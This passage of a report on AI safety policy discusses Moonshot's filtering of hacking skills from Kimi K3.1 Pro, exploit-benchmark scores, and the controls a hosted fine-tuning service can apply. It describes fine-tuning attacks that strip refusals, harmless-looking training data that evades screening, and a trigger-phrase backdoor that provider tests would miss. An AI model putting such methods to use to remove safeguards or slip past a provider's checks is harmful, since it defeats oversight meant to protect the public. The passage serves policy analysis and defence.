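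Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For a program such as the Linux kernel, the model gets the source code, the compiled version and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the original K3 scored 33.3% on the same test and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

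Without the data removal, the new training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 points. The removal prevented 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. All four percentages match whole numbers out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so if the test has 21 tasks, the 9.5-point difference is only two tasks.

This result is much weaker than the one in biology, probably for two reasons. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered everything from the start. Hacking also depends less on rare facts. A model that has learned to read unfamiliar code, find mistakes and test its ideas already has most of what it needs to write an exploit, and Moonshot couldn't remove those abilities without ruining the model's ability to program.

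No one appears to have publicly tested whether fine-tuning restores the skills that Moonshot removed. Restoring them would probably be easier than in the biology experiment, because public descriptions of software flaws are plentiful and an attacker can check automatically whether an exploit works. But the answer would change little, since the released model already solves four fifths of the tasks.

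An independent test by AISI in December confirmed the filtered model's capabilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones, and that it was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Moonshot had defended the release by saying K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review. The December result is consistent with the first claim, because Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model. But the result also means the release made a new level of attack ability available without a provider's controls. By Moonshot's exploit test, however, the release added little, because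 DeepSeek's open model scored higher.

### What a hosted service can control

A developer can instead keep the weights private and sell fine-tuning as a service. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief, that this brings the risk of closed models close to that of open ones, citing their $0.20 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack shows that keeping the weights private isn't enough to protect the safeguards, but the provider still has several chances to intervene that it would lose by publishing the weights.

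A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the training data before the job runs. This catches openly harmful examples but, as the same experiments showed, can miss harmless-looking ones that also break the safeguards. Screening also means inspecting customers' data, a privacy drawback that Henderson and colleagues acknowledge. That could lead a hospital with patient records to use an adapter on its own machines instead.

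Testing the finished model can catch damage that screening misses, including accidental damage, but the provider has to decide how much damage to allow. Ordinary datasets also weaken refusals, so a strict limit would turn away honest customers, while a loose one would let some attackers through. A customer could also train the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, which the provider's test questions would be unlikely to include. Henderson and colleagues suggest repeating the original safety training after each customer's job. This could repair ordinary damage, but it costs extra and may undo some of what the customer paid for.

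While the tuned model is in use, the provider can run a separate filter on prompts and answers. The customer's training doesn't change this filter, so it can still block harmful answers from a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Such filters make mistakes, and O'Brien and colleagues expect some attacks to get past them. If the provider notices misuse, it can withdraw the tuned model and close the account. But it can't take back answers the customer has already received, and the customer may return under another name.

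A host could also combine these controls with a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping sensitive biology out of the weights and in a separate database that only trusted users can reach. A vaccine laboratory could then use the model fully, while an unknown customer who removed its refusals would still lack the information. With published weights, the developer cannot control which documents people give the model.

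These controls are much less effective when the base model is public. The documentation for Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service uses an open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, as an example, and a customer whom Tinker turned away could train the same adapter on a consumer graphics card. Size gives the largest models some protection, since K3 would fill at least eighteen 80 GB GPUs even at 4 bits per weight. A provider that lets customers download adapters for a public model also gives up the controls it could apply after the download.

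Henderson and colleagues recommend that providers warn honest customers that fine-tuning may remove the original safeguards, and that companies share their safety tools so customers can restore any that are lost. Both measures would also help people who fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes.

### Rules for people who modify a model

Governments could place duties on the person who changes a model as well as on its developer. The European Union's AI Act does this, but only for large changes. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission treats compute as a rough sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

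Almost no adapter comes near this threshold. Even the long attack in *Deep Ignorance* falls far short. For a given model, the compute for full training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the attack used about

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

of the original compute. The threshold is 600 times higher, and removing refusals takes far less training than this attack.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A threshold low enough to catch a five-minute training run would also cover companies teaching a model their product names, and it would still miss edits that remove refusals without any training. The current rule sensibly spares small developers from paperwork meant for the makers of large models. But as a result, a provider's duties will rarely apply to the people who remove safeguards, although other laws still cover what they do with the model.

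A rule could instead depend on what the modified model is for. China's draft export controls from October 2026 take this approach to hacking tools. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* reports that they would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. Such a rule could cover an adapter trained to write malware, even if training it took little compute. It would be harder to apply to a general coding model such as K3.1 Pro, which can find flaws because it is good at programming. It would also be hard to enforce against someone who trains an adapter and never publishes it. Model repositories and hosting companies are easier to regulate, since they can remove adapters advertised as removing safeguards. But they can't delete copies people have already downloaded.
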